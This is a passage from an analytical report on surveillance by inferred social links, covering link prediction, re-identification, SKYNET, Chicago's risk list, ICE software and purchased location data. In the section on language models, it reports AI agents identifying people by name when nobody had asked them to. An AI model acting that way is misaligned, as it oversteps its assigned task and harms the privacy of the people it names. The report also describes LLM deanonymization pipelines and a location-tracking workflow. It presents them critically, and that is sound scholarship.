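The Adamic-Adar score did about 55 times better than chance, yet 92 percent of its predictions were wrong. The best result in any of the five fields was about 16 percent correct. Both methods also miss links between people who have no contacts in common, such as the 83 percent of new pairs in condensed matter physics that had been at least three hops apart.

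Physicists start working together for many reasons that don't appear in a network, such as a move to another university. A relationship that already exists but is missing from the records may be easier to detect. Still, a program built to predict future links could place someone one hop from a suspect because it predicts a future call between them.

### Ties inferred from calls and places

Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer (2009) used phone data to infer existing friendships. They gave 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology phones that logged calls and detected other participants' phones nearby. After nine months, they could infer 95 percent of the friendships participants reported, because friends called each other and spent time together in distinctive patterns.

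The 95 percent figure does not show how many of the inferred friendships would be false in a larger population. A group of 94 people forms 4,371 pairs, most of which are not friends. A method that wrongly labeled 1 percent of those non-friend pairs as friends would add about 40 false friendships.

David Crandall and colleagues (2010) used only the times and places of about 38 million photos that half a million people had uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They looked for people who had repeatedly been in roughly the same place at roughly the same time. Knight reported in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* that three such coincidences gave a 5 percent chance of a social tie. This is much higher than for two users picked at random, but an agency that treated every such pair as connected would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

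Even repeated coincidences in location do not always show that two people know each other. Commuters may take the same train every morning for years without speaking, and students may use the same library at the same hours. Jude, Sam's next-door neighbor, had no path to Sam in the phone records, but location data would show their phones close together every night. The inferred link would be correct, since the two talk every evening, but the data would look much the same if they had never met.

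Location data resembles call data more closely when researchers compare whole towns. Coscia and Hausmann (2015), in *Evidence That Calls-Based and Mobility Networks Are Isomorphic*, analyzed more than two billion calls from about seven million phone numbers in Colombia. They built one network from calls between municipalities and another from people's trips. After they adjusted for distance, which discourages travel more than calls, the two networks divided the country into nearly the same clusters. An agency without call records could therefore use location data to learn which towns are in close contact, but the study does not support inferring that two particular travelers know each other.

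### Embeddings and graph neural networks

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg chose their formulas by hand, but later methods let software learn which patterns are associated with links. Many of them give each person an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The software adjusts the numbers until people who are linked, or who have similar surroundings in the network, are close together. It then predicts links between people whose positions are close but who have no recorded contact.

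A common way to measure how close two embeddings are is to multiply their matching numbers and add the results. Suppose Sam's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), Emil's is (0.8, 0.3) and Ivan's is (0.1, 0.9). Sam and Emil score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, while Sam and Ivan score 0.27, so the software ranks Emil as the more likely contact. Real embeddings are longer, typically 128 numbers per person (Menand and Seshadhri, 2024, *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*). The individual numbers usually have no plain meaning, so an analyst can't explain a score by pointing to a shared friend.

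A graph neural network computes embeddings in rounds. Each person starts with a few numbers, such as how many calls they make and how long they usually wait between them. In each round, the network combines a person's numbers with a weighted average of their contacts' numbers, and training determines the weights. After one round, Sam's embedding reflects Ana, Ben and Carl. After two, it also reflects Dina, Emil and Farah, whose numbers influenced those of Sam's direct contacts in the first round.

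The software therefore uses the records of people two hops away to describe Sam, even if no analyst ever looks at those records. To find the most likely links in a whole network, it has to compute embeddings for everyone, and it doesn't need a suspect to start.

### Recognizing a person from a pattern of contacts

The same technique can recognize one person in two sets of records. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 43,606 customers of a mobile phone company. The software was given one week of a customer's calls and texts and had to find the same customer in records from earlier weeks, in which everyone had a different pseudonym. This method did not need the two sets of records to have any phone numbers in common, whereas AT&T's matching of replacement phones depended on both phones calling the same numbers.

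Creţu and colleagues trained a graph neural network on sets of three examples, with two weeks of one person's activity and one week of someone else's. The network turned each week into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and training moved the same person's two embeddings closer together and pushed the other person's away. To identify a customer, the software picked the person whose earlier embedding was closest to the customer's.

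| Records the software could use | Correct, one week apart | Correct, 20 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own calls and texts (one hop) | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Also those of the customer's contacts (two hops) | 52.4% | 24.3% |

A third hop raised the one-week result only to 56.7 percent. With two hops, the right customer was among the software's ten best guesses 77.2 percent of the time. People with more calls and texts were easier to recognize. The success rate fell in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the software had learned people's routines.

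The researchers also tried the method on Bluetooth data from 587 university students, which recorded whose phones were near each other. The method identified the right student 26.4 percent of the time from direct encounters alone. Removing names from call or location records therefore gives limited protection against an agency that already has a sample of the target's activity.

For an investigation, however, these error rates are high. The software's top choice was wrong almost half the time after one week and three times out of four after twenty weeks. The test was also easier than many real searches, because the customer was always in the data. An investigator may be looking for someone who isn't there, and a program that always returns its closest match will then return the wrong person.

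### Language models that match accounts to people

Large language models can identify people from what they write, without any record of whom they contact. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a user's posts and extracts clues, such as jobs, cities and hobbies.
2. The software turns the clues into an embedding and finds the most similar profiles in another database.
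3. A language model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is and reports only matches above a chosen threshold.

In one test, researchers gave the system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They had removed names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of reported matches were correct, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older method, adapted from a 2008 study that identified Netflix users by their film ratings, found 0.1 percent.

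Lermen and colleagues also let a language model search the web by itself. Given anonymized descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between one and four dollars. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues but would have needed hours per person, so the main change is that such searches are now cheap enough to run on thousands of people.

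The Hacker News users had all publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and people who do this probably leave more clues than people who want to stay anonymous. People are also much easier to match when they have written more. In a test that matched people by the films they discussed on Reddit, the system found 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90 percent precision, meaning that 90 percent of the matches it reported were correct.

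Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a matching account, the system could find at least 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. To do so, it would have to falsely match no more than about one in a million of the users who have no matching account. The researchers tested only about 5,000 such users, too few to measure so low a rate. A true rate of one in 10,000 could easily produce no errors in a test of that size, but it would reduce precision to about 8 percent.

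Other studies support the general finding. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) matched anonymous reviews by the same author among tens of thousands of texts, with accuracy well above chance. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), AI agents based on Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 test cases without being asked to identify anyone. An analyst who asked such an agent only to summarize records could therefore receive a name that no official had approved looking for. Instructions to protect privacy reduced these unrequested identifications, but the agents then did worse at their assigned task.

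### How often inferred links are right

Researchers often report a link prediction method's AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen real link higher than a randomly chosen pair with no link. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

*Spatiotemporal Link Formation Prediction in Social Learning Networks Using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) prefers AUC to plain accuracy because almost all pairs of people in a large network are unlinked, so a program that never predicts a link is nearly always right. AUC can also be misleading. A program that scores a real link higher than 99 percent of unlinked pairs has an excellent AUC, but in a network with a trillion unlinked pairs, ten billion of them still score higher than the real link.

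Menand and Seshadhri checked how much this matters using each person's ten most likely links. They counted how many were real and divided by ten, or by the person's actual number of links if that was smaller. The table shows the average result on ogbl-collab, a standard test network.

| Method | AUC | Average score for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| HOP-Rec | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| BoostNE | 0.92 | 0.00 |
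| Role2Vec | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Node2Vec | 0.83 | 0.19 |

BoostNE has an AUC of 0.92 but almost never puts a real link in anyone's top ten. The Adamic-Adar formula does as well as the best learned method in the table, and an analyst can check its result by hand. Menand and Seshadhri proved that short embeddings, compared by multiplying and adding as in the example with Sam, cannot make the real links stand out for many people in a large, sparse network. Their proof does not cover every way of comparing embeddings, so newer methods may do better.

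The phone study by Creţu and colleagues shows the same problem. An older method they tested for comparison had an AUC of 0.868 but identified only 0.3 percent of customers. Their own method had an AUC of 0.998 and identified 52.4 percent. At a setting that wrongly accepts 5 percent of non-matching pairs, either method would accept about 2,180 wrong people for each customer.

Many tests also contain a far higher share of real links than the full network does. *Characterizing Social Media Behavior under Limited Observability* (2026) describes a network of 1,563,421 social media users with 1,113,811 recorded retweet links, or about one link for every 1.1 million possible pairs. The test used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and the paper acknowledges that this does not reflect the full network.

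Suppose a method finds 90 percent of real links and wrongly accepts 1 percent of unlinked pairs. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, its precision is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. Applied to every pair in the retweet network, it would predict about a million real links and 12 billion false ones, so about one in 12,000 predicted links would be real. The problem gets worse as networks grow. As *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) explains, the number of missing links in a sparse network grows in proportion to the number of people, while the number of unlinked pairs grows with the square of the number of people.

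An agency could avoid most of these errors by accepting only the highest scores, or by considering only people near a suspect. It would then need to know how the method performs on those harder cases, which standard tests don't measure. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found that the ranking of methods could change considerably when the test had ten unlinked pairs for every link, and warned that conclusions from balanced tests may be wrong.

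Unlinked pairs chosen at random are also unusually easy to recognize. In a network of Amazon products analyzed in *Columnar-Embedder* (2026), about 96 percent of the real links joined products with a shared neighbor, while 91 percent of the random unlinked pairs had none. This makes the test much easier than an analyst's task, because everyone two hops from Sam shares at least one contact with Sam. Real links also tend to involve nodes with many connections. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) found that a method using only the number of connections could score close to the best possible on the standard test. On phone records, such a method would mostly predict links to hubs.

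None of these tests used an intelligence agency's data. An agency might have better information, such as a combination of calls, locations and messages, and its suspects' behavior might stand out. But it would have fewer confirmed examples to check its results against. A high AUC on a public network is therefore weak evidence that an inferred link to a particular suspect is correct.

### What an inferred link does to a hop limit

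An inferred link can shorten the distance between people in a network, just as a new phone call can. If software links Sam to Dina and a two-hop search from Sam treats the link like a call, Dina moves to hop one and her father, Gus, enters the search, although nobody has made a new call.

If each person adds 75 new contacts, as PCLOB assumed, one inferred link can add 75 people to the search, and ten can add up to 750. A link to someone outside the search, such as Jude, can add that person as well.

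Matching a second phone or account to the suspect can have a much larger effect. Under the 2015 law, the NSA did not count a link between two identifiers of the same person as a hop. If software wrongly matched a stranger's phone to Sam, that phone would therefore become another starting point, at distance zero.

| What the software adds | Distance from the suspect | Most people it can add to a two-hop search |
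|---|---|---|
| A link from the suspect to someone at hop two | 1 | 75 |
| A link from the suspect to someone outside the search | 1 | 76 |
| A stranger's phone, mistaken for the suspect's | 0 | 5,701 |

A correct match would usually add fewer people, because someone's old and new phones tend to call many of the same numbers.

Errors can account for most of the growth in the search. If each person has 75 contacts, 5,625 people are two hops from the suspect. Suppose ten of them have a real but unrecorded relationship with the suspect, and the software finds 90 percent of such relationships but wrongly links 1 percent of the others to the suspect. It will infer nine correct links and about 56 false ones. These links can bring 4,875 more people into the search, about 4,200 of them through false links. All of these people were previously three hops away, and the two-hop limit was meant to exclude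 them.

No U.S. surveillance statute appears to say that an inferred link counts as a hop. The USA FREEDOM Act did not mention inferred links. The House Judiciary Committee's 2015 report on the Act did not accept similar calling patterns or physical proximity as hops. That reading would rule out most of the links described here as a basis for demanding someone's records, but a committee report explains a law and is not binding. The two-hop limit has since lapsed, and it never applied to chaining through metadata collected abroad.

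If Congress brought back a two-hop limit and counted inferred links as hops, a search could grow in the ways shown above. Excluding inferred links would keep Gus out of the search but would not stop an agency from computing the link between Sam and Dina in data it already holds, or from using that link in a risk score. An official might also cite the link as a reason to investigate Dina directly. The NSA's lawyers advised in 2008 that suspicion based only on contact required direct contact, and an inferred link would presumably have failed that test. Records sought with an FBI national security letter need only be relevant to an investigation, and the 2015 act's rules for these letters do not address whether a software estimate is enough to show relevance.

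Inferred links are also as hard to audit as AT&T's communities of interest. Even an auditor with the software, its data and its settings could confirm only that the software had linked Sam to Dina, and would need other evidence to find out whether the two know each other.

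## Scoring people by their connections, from SKYNET to current agency software

An inferred link still connects someone to a particular suspect. An agency can also score a whole population and start with whoever ranks highest. In the earlier example, a contact chain from Sam never reaches Jude, but a scoring program scores and ranks all eleven people, including Jude.

Such a program usually learns from known cases, but these are not seeds in the legal sense. Suspicion about a seed gave the NSA a reason to look at the people connected to it. The software uses known cases only to learn which patterns to look for. The people who match may never have been in contact with anyone in those cases, so there may be no chain of contacts to which a hop limit could apply.

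### SKYNET

The NSA's SKYNET program ranked mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al Qaeda couriers' phones. Couriers were valuable targets because they could lead to senior figures who avoided phones. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA located Osama bin Laden's hiding place after tracking a courier through cell phone calling patterns. Most public information about SKYNET comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), slides dated June 2012 that Snowden leaked.

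The researchers began with about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They stressed that they were searching "without using any call chaining techniques". At least in testing, they left out numbers belonging to the United States and its four closest intelligence partners. The method worked roughly like this:

1. The software calculates 80 features for each phone from its records, such as how many different cell towers it used and how much incoming voice traffic it had per day.
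2. The researchers supply seven known courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. They add 100,000 random phones and assume that none belongs to a courier.
3. The software builds a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the phone used more than a certain number of towers, and ends by classifying the phone as a courier's or not.
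4. The more trees classify a phone as a courier's, the higher its score. The software scores all 55 million phones and ranks them.

To test the method, the researchers left out one courier phone at a time, trained the software on the other six and checked how the one they had left out scored. They then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

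| Training examples | Other phones wrongly flagged when half the couriers are found | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 50% | 0.64 on average |
| Seven known courier phones | 0.18% | 5 |
| The seven plus numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

These error rates rest on very little data. With seven courier phones, finding half means finding three or four. The lower false alarm rate, 0.008 percent of 100,000 phones, is eight phones. The statistician Patrick Ball, quoted in SC Magazine, called the random forest a good algorithm but considered the training data too limited and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

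Another measure on the slides got worse when the researchers added examples. They divided 1 by the rank of each held-back courier and averaged the results, which gave 1/9.9 with the original examples and 1/14 with the larger set. The average would also have been about 1/14 if one of the seven couriers had ranked second and the other six thousands of places lower, so a program could get a respectable average while missing almost every courier.

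The 21 phones already under surveillance are better evidence that the ranking did better than chance, since a random 500 phones would rarely have included more than one or two. But they weren't necessarily couriers' phones. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included alleged members of al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been training examples, which would make the result less impressive.

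### Why most flagged phones would be wrong

A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent looks low until one applies it to 55 million phones. If *N* is the number of phones, *T* the number that belong to couriers, *r* the share of couriers the software finds and *f* the share of other phones it wrongly flags, the share of flagged phones that are correct is

*rT* ÷ (*rT* + *f*(*N* − *T*))

Nobody outside the NSA knows *T*, and the agency probably didn't know it either. Suppose there were 1,000 courier phones and the software found half of them. It would flag 500 phones correctly and about 99,000 wrongly, so only about 0.5 percent of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives 99,000 false positives. At the lower false alarm rate, the software would flag about 4,400 phones wrongly, and about 10 percent of the 4,900 flagged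 phones would belong to couriers.

| Assumed courier phones | Correct at 0.18% false alarms | Correct at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The rarer the people an agency is looking for, the less a flag means, even if the software performs exactly as well as before.

Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, doubt that agencies could fix this with more training data. Terrorist attacks differ widely in motive and planning, so a new attacker may leave traces unlike those of any earlier one. An agency could add people from its watch lists to the training examples, but the lists contain many people who are not threats, and the software would learn to repeat those mistakes. Couriers are somewhat easier to identify than lone attackers, because their work requires regular travel and contact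 with an organization, but the base-rate problem applies to both.

### A journalist near the top

Among phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA put Zaidan's photo on a slide with the label "member of al-Qa'ida" and a terrorist watch-list number. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and received taped messages from him for broadcast. He told The Intercept he was "absolutely" not a member.

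The software may have done what its designers wanted. A reporter who travels to meet al Qaeda's leaders can behave much like a courier, and following either could lead to those leaders. But travel and call records don't show why someone made a trip, so the score was no evidence that Zaidan belonged to al Qaeda.

The score probably did not first put Zaidan under suspicion, since The Intercept inferred from the watch-list number that the government already had a file on him. The software's role is therefore less alarming, but the way it was tested is more worrying. The researchers presented the match as a sign of success. If they judge a program by how many watch-listed people it finds, it gets credit for flagging someone who was listed by mistake.

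### "Only a way to set priorities"

Defenders of such programs reply that nobody acts on a score alone. Analysts use the scores to decide where to look first, then use other intelligence to rule out false alarms. An agency that reads only the 500 highest-scoring files never has to deal with 99,000 false alarms, and the highest scores are likely to be more accurate than the rest.

A second set of NSA slides, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), supports part of this reply. It lists the courier model as one of many tools and includes a "human in the loop" who would evaluate and prioritize travel reports. Analysts could ask who had traveled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveler called on arrival, who often swapped handsets, and which of these travelers were "one or two hops" from a suspect. Here the hop count made a person look more suspicious but did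 not limit whom the analysts could examine.

Under the procedure in the same slides, analysts look for phones that share contacts or meeting places with a suspicious traveler, then repeat the search with the phones they find. The FISA court's orders for the domestic call records allowed analysts to use a result as a new seed only if it met the suspicion standard. Those orders did not cover the SKYNET records, which came in bulk from major Pakistani phone companies.

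No public information shows how the NSA used the results, or whether it refined the program or dropped it after 2012. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions. In 2014 Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said that "we kill people based on metadata", but did not tie this to SKYNET. SC Magazine examined the claim that the algorithm was killing thousands of innocent people and concluded that it probably wasn't. The slides describe a research project to find leads, so it would be wrong to treat the 99,000 as a kill list, though it can't be assumed that every high score was carefully reviewed.

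### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In Chicago, outside researchers and the city's inspector general could directly examine how officials used such scores. The police department began using risk models in 2012 to predict who would be involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. It spent $3.8 million in federal grants on them.

The first version relied entirely on connections. It counted how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). It also counted links one step further out, through a third person who had been arrested with each of them. The model used five years of arrests and gave recent ones more weight. It was a two-hop search through arrest records, but it started from murder victims and was meant to estimate who might be killed next.

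In all, 17,754 people with arrest records had at least one such link to a homicide victim. Police staff reviewed the highest scores and in March 2013 sent district commanders a list of 426 people. They told the commanders to act on the list but gave them little guidance on how. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply had officers contact the people on it, at home or when they happened to see them.

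Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated this pilot. Choosing people for the list at random would have allowed the clearest test, but the police would not do it. The researchers instead drew a comparison group from people with similar scores who had stayed off the list, either because they lived in a district with many high scorers or because staff had removed them. They gave more weight to people who resembled those on the list in age, arrests, earlier police contact and other respects, which made the group equivalent to 273 people. They then adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score and second-degree links.

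| Outcome over the following year | People on the list, compared with similar people |
|---|---|
| Killed | No clear difference |
| Shot | No clear difference |
| Arrested for murder | No clear difference |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times as likely |
| Had any recorded interaction with police | 39% more likely |

The list did not protect the people it was supposed to protect. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month, but the researchers found a similar drop when they pretended the list had started several months earlier. They attributed the decline to an existing trend.

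The increase in arrests is harder to interpret, because only nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting. People on the list may have committed more shootings, or police may have been more likely to catch them. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. If so, police were using a model of who might be killed to decide whom to investigate. The researchers acknowledged that this may have identified more perpetrators, but they did not find that the additional police contact explained the arrests.

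Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were among the 426 on the list. About 0.7 percent of the people on the list were killed, compared with 0.003 percent of residents without a criminal record. The model had found people at much higher risk than average, but 423 of them were not killed. Later versions apparently did better. Their developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people became involved in gun violence within eighteen months. If that figure included arrests for shootings, the police could have raised it by looking for suspects on the list.

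### From 426 people to 399,412

The program soon covered far more people. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The department scored everyone it had arrested within a four-year period, including people with no history of violence. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for them.

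The fifth version no longer counted co-arrests. It used a person's age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, incidents as a victim, and gang affiliation. Police training material still described the old co-arrest variable. One district commander thought about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified only 16.3 percent as gang members.

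The scores spread beyond a narrow program for offering help. All sworn personnel could look them up, officers cited them in arrest reports, and the department shared them with the county sheriff and prosecutors. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The models also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old ones.

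This is strong evidence against assuming that a score will only set priorities. The written policies described the score as one factor among several, but the department had no system for checking how officers used it. The department ended the program on November 1, 2019.

### Agency software in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies now publish inventories of their AI systems, which give outsiders a partial view of such software. Law enforcement is the leading use of AI at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department rated 35 of these uses as "high impact", meaning their output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

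FedScoop reported that the data company Palantir appeared in the DHS inventory for the first time in 2025. Palantir supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with a system called ELITE. 404 Media's *ELITE*, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a map of potential deportation targets with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, some of the address data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services.

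The user guide, as the ACLU quotes it, describes ELITE as "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics". DHS's own inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a narrower use, in which generative AI extracts addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants so that officers can build leads. The two descriptions are compatible, because the entry may cover only the part of the system that uses AI.

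DHS at first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not. Federal guidance requires minimum risk-management practices for high-impact systems. The "principal basis" test makes it easier to exempt software that ranks people and leaves the final decision to an officer, even if the ranking largely determines whose case the officer opens. A wrong address can also lead officers to the home of someone who is not on the map.

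ICE also uses a language model for its tip line. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* explains that the model summarizes and categorizes each tip so that staff can find urgent ones sooner. This too is a form of ranking, because a miscategorized tip may wait longer or get attention it does not deserve. DHS rated the tool "not high-impact". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists another pilot, the LIGER GenAI Toolkit, and a reported $30 million award to Palantir for a larger platform called ImmigrationOS.

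None of the public descriptions of these ICE tools shows that they score people by their contacts.

| System | What it ranks or sorts | Does it use links between people? |
|---|---|---|
| SKYNET, 2012 | Phones in Pakistan | Yes: shared contacts and hops from suspects |
| Chicago list, first version | People with arrest records | Yes: co-arrests up to two steps away |
| Chicago list, fifth version | Everyone arrested in four years | Co-arrests no, gang affiliation yes |
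| ELITE | Potential deportation targets and their addresses | Not mentioned |
| ICE tip processing | Tips from the public | Not mentioned |
| ImmigrationOS | Unclear | Unclear |

The silence is only weak evidence that ICE does not use such links. An AI inventory need not include a program that only lists a person's relatives, housemates or phone contacts, because such a program needs no machine learning. Much of the contract record is also not public. Just Futures Law, a legal group, has sued for unredacted Palantir contracts and ImmigrationOS training material, 404 Media reported. In a later update to its inventory, DHS also deleted the risk-management information for a license-plate tool that it rated high-impact, according to FedScoop.

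Officials' descriptions of these systems can also be hard to reconcile with what the software does. An April letter from the Office of Representative Goldman (2026) cites an ICE officer's sworn testimony in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, a federal case in Oregon. It then quotes Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, who told a Senate committee in February 2026 that "we don't have a database" when asked about one holding addresses, license plates or facial recognition data. The statement could be literally true if ICE searches many separate databases through one program, but this makes little difference to the person in the dossier. Agencies also feed purchased data into their internal systems, as Bowman and Dwyer (2026) point out in *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*. Germany's constitutional court treats the automated analysis of data police already hold as an intrusion in its own right.

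### Was analysts' limited time a safeguard?

Before such software existed, an agency could collect far more records than its staff had time to read. Some people argue that this limit protected privacy better than many legal rules did. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point about GPS tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012). The worry that AI would remove this protection was part of the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

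The Stanford researchers' estimate of 25,000 people within two hops of a suspect shows how strong the protection could be. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each person, the whole group takes

25,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 4,167 hours

The two-hop limit would have allowed analysts to read about all 25,000 people connected to a single suspect, but that would take about two years of full-time work. No agency would do this routinely, so analysts would look at a few promising contacts and skip the rest.

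Automation removes this limit on scoring. Chicago's police department scored 399,412 people, a job that would have taken analysts more than 66,000 hours at ten minutes per person. The score was available when an officer looked someone up or wrote an arrest report, so it could affect people whose files nobody had read in full.

The effect on reading is smaller. Latin Times reports one person's estimate that Palantir's system for ICE, which joins 30 to 40 datasets, has cut investigative work from hours to between 10 and 15 minutes. If it is right, and the work used to take three hours, an officer can now investigate 12 to 18 times as many people. But investigating 25,000 people would still take 4,167 to 6,250 hours. The example above already assumes the automated pace of ten minutes per person.

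An agency can get around this by letting software choose whom to read about. If a program scores all 25,000 people and an analyst reads only the top 1 percent, the reading takes about 42 hours. The agency can then examine far more people than its analysts have time to read about. Language models could also take over more of the reading. Lermen and colleagues reported a cost of one to four dollars per search for identifying forum users. At that rate, similar searches on all 25,000 people would cost between $25,000 and $100,000, and many could run at the same time.

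Agencies can fairly argue that scoring spares most people human attention. If the software correctly rules out 24,750 of the 25,000, no stranger reads about those people's calls. Overworked analysts also make mistakes, and might pick contacts by hunch or prejudice. Whether the software does better depends on its error rate for the people it ranks, and none of the public ICE documents gives that rate.

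Even if software does all the scoring and reading, an agency has only so many officers to interview people, watch them or knock on their doors. This limits how many people it can act against, but does little to protect someone whose score sits in a file until their next traffic stop. The shortage of analysts was also a practical rather than a legal limit, so an agency can buy software to overcome it without the court approval it would need to add a seed under the 2015 law.

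## Government purchases of location and internet data, 2017 to 2026

Federal agencies have bought the locations of millions of phones, and records of Americans' internet traffic, from data brokers. These companies collect and sell personal information, usually without dealing directly with the people it describes. A hop limit works only if a court order attaches conditions to the records, and a purchase involves no court order.

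The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It does not cover data brokers, which barely existed when Congress passed it. As the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* explains, a company that can't sell records to an agency can sell them to a broker, which can then sell them to the agency.

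### From a phone app to an agency's map

Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, traces the route such data takes. If Sam, the suspect in the earlier example, checked a weather app, the phone's location could reach an agency like this:

1. Sam lets the app use the phone's location. The phone also has an advertising identifier, a string of letters and numbers that lets advertisers recognize it across different apps.
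2. The location leaves the phone in one of two ways. A broker may have paid the app's developer to include a piece of the broker's code, which can sometimes report locations even when the app is closed. Or the app may auction its ad space. The auction sends the phone's identifier, coordinates and internet address to many potential advertisers within milliseconds, and even the losing bidders can keep the data.
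3. An aggregator combines records from many suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Gravy Analytics, a major aggregator, bought from suppliers that had themselves bought from others.
4. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sells the data to government customers. Its marketing material advertised more than 250 million devices and over 15 billion location points a day.
5. Babel Street, a data analytics company, makes Venntel's data searchable through a tool called Locate X.
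6. An analyst draws a shape on a map and chooses a period. Locate X lists the devices that were there, and the analyst can follow any of them backward and forward for weeks or months.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acknowledged in an internal document obtained by 404 Media that some of its location data came from advertising auctions. No judge has to approve a search of data bought this way, and none of the companies or agencies that handle it has to tell Sam.

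### Putting a name to an advertising identifier

A phone is usually at its owner's home overnight and at the owner's workplace during working hours, and those two locations together often point to one person. Vendors have still described this location data as anonymous because it carries an advertising identifier instead of a name.

Suppose that a city has 400,000 phones, that 40 of them spend most nights on Sam's block and that 500 spend working hours at the hospital where Sam works. If where people live had nothing to do with where they work, the expected number of phones that fit both descriptions by chance would be

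40 × 500 ÷ 400,000 = 0.05

A phone that fits both is therefore very probably Sam's. Jude, the next-door neighbor, keeps a phone a few meters away overnight but takes it somewhere else in the morning. The method works less well for people who work from home or couples who share a workplace.

Resch cites a 2013 study of 1.5 million people in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of them. A pattern singled out this way has no name attached, but the name is often easy to find. An investigator for Atlas Privacy got trial access to Locate X and looked up the phones in a New Jersey courthouse parking lot reserved for jurors. Using a few days of location data, the investigator followed one likely juror's phone to a home address. Other companies sell lists that match advertising identifiers to names, email addresses and home addresses.

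### Chaining from a place

With this data, an analyst can start a chain without a suspect. The analyst can list the phones at a political meeting, look for other phones that are often near them, and repeat the search with those. Venntel told DHS in its marketing that its data could "pinpoint known associates".

The following illustrative count uses invented numbers. It assumes that 60 phones were at the meeting, each phone leads to 15 new ones, and no two phones lead to the same one. The last column differs only in that six of the people at the meeting live in apartment buildings, each with 300 other phones that spend every night nearby.

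| Phones in the search | 15 new phones each | Six people live in apartment buildings |
|---|---|---|
| At the meeting | 60 | 60 |
| Often near those | 900 | 2,610 |
| Often near the second group | 13,500 | 39,150 |

The apartment buildings have the same effect as hubs in a phone network. An analyst could remove them by ignoring phones that are close together only at night, but this would also remove people who live with someone at the meeting.

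The old hop limit would not have covered any step of this search. Officials did not have to suspect anyone at the meeting, phone companies had no record of contact between these people, and no court controlled the data. Because the links are inferred, many would join people who have never spoken.

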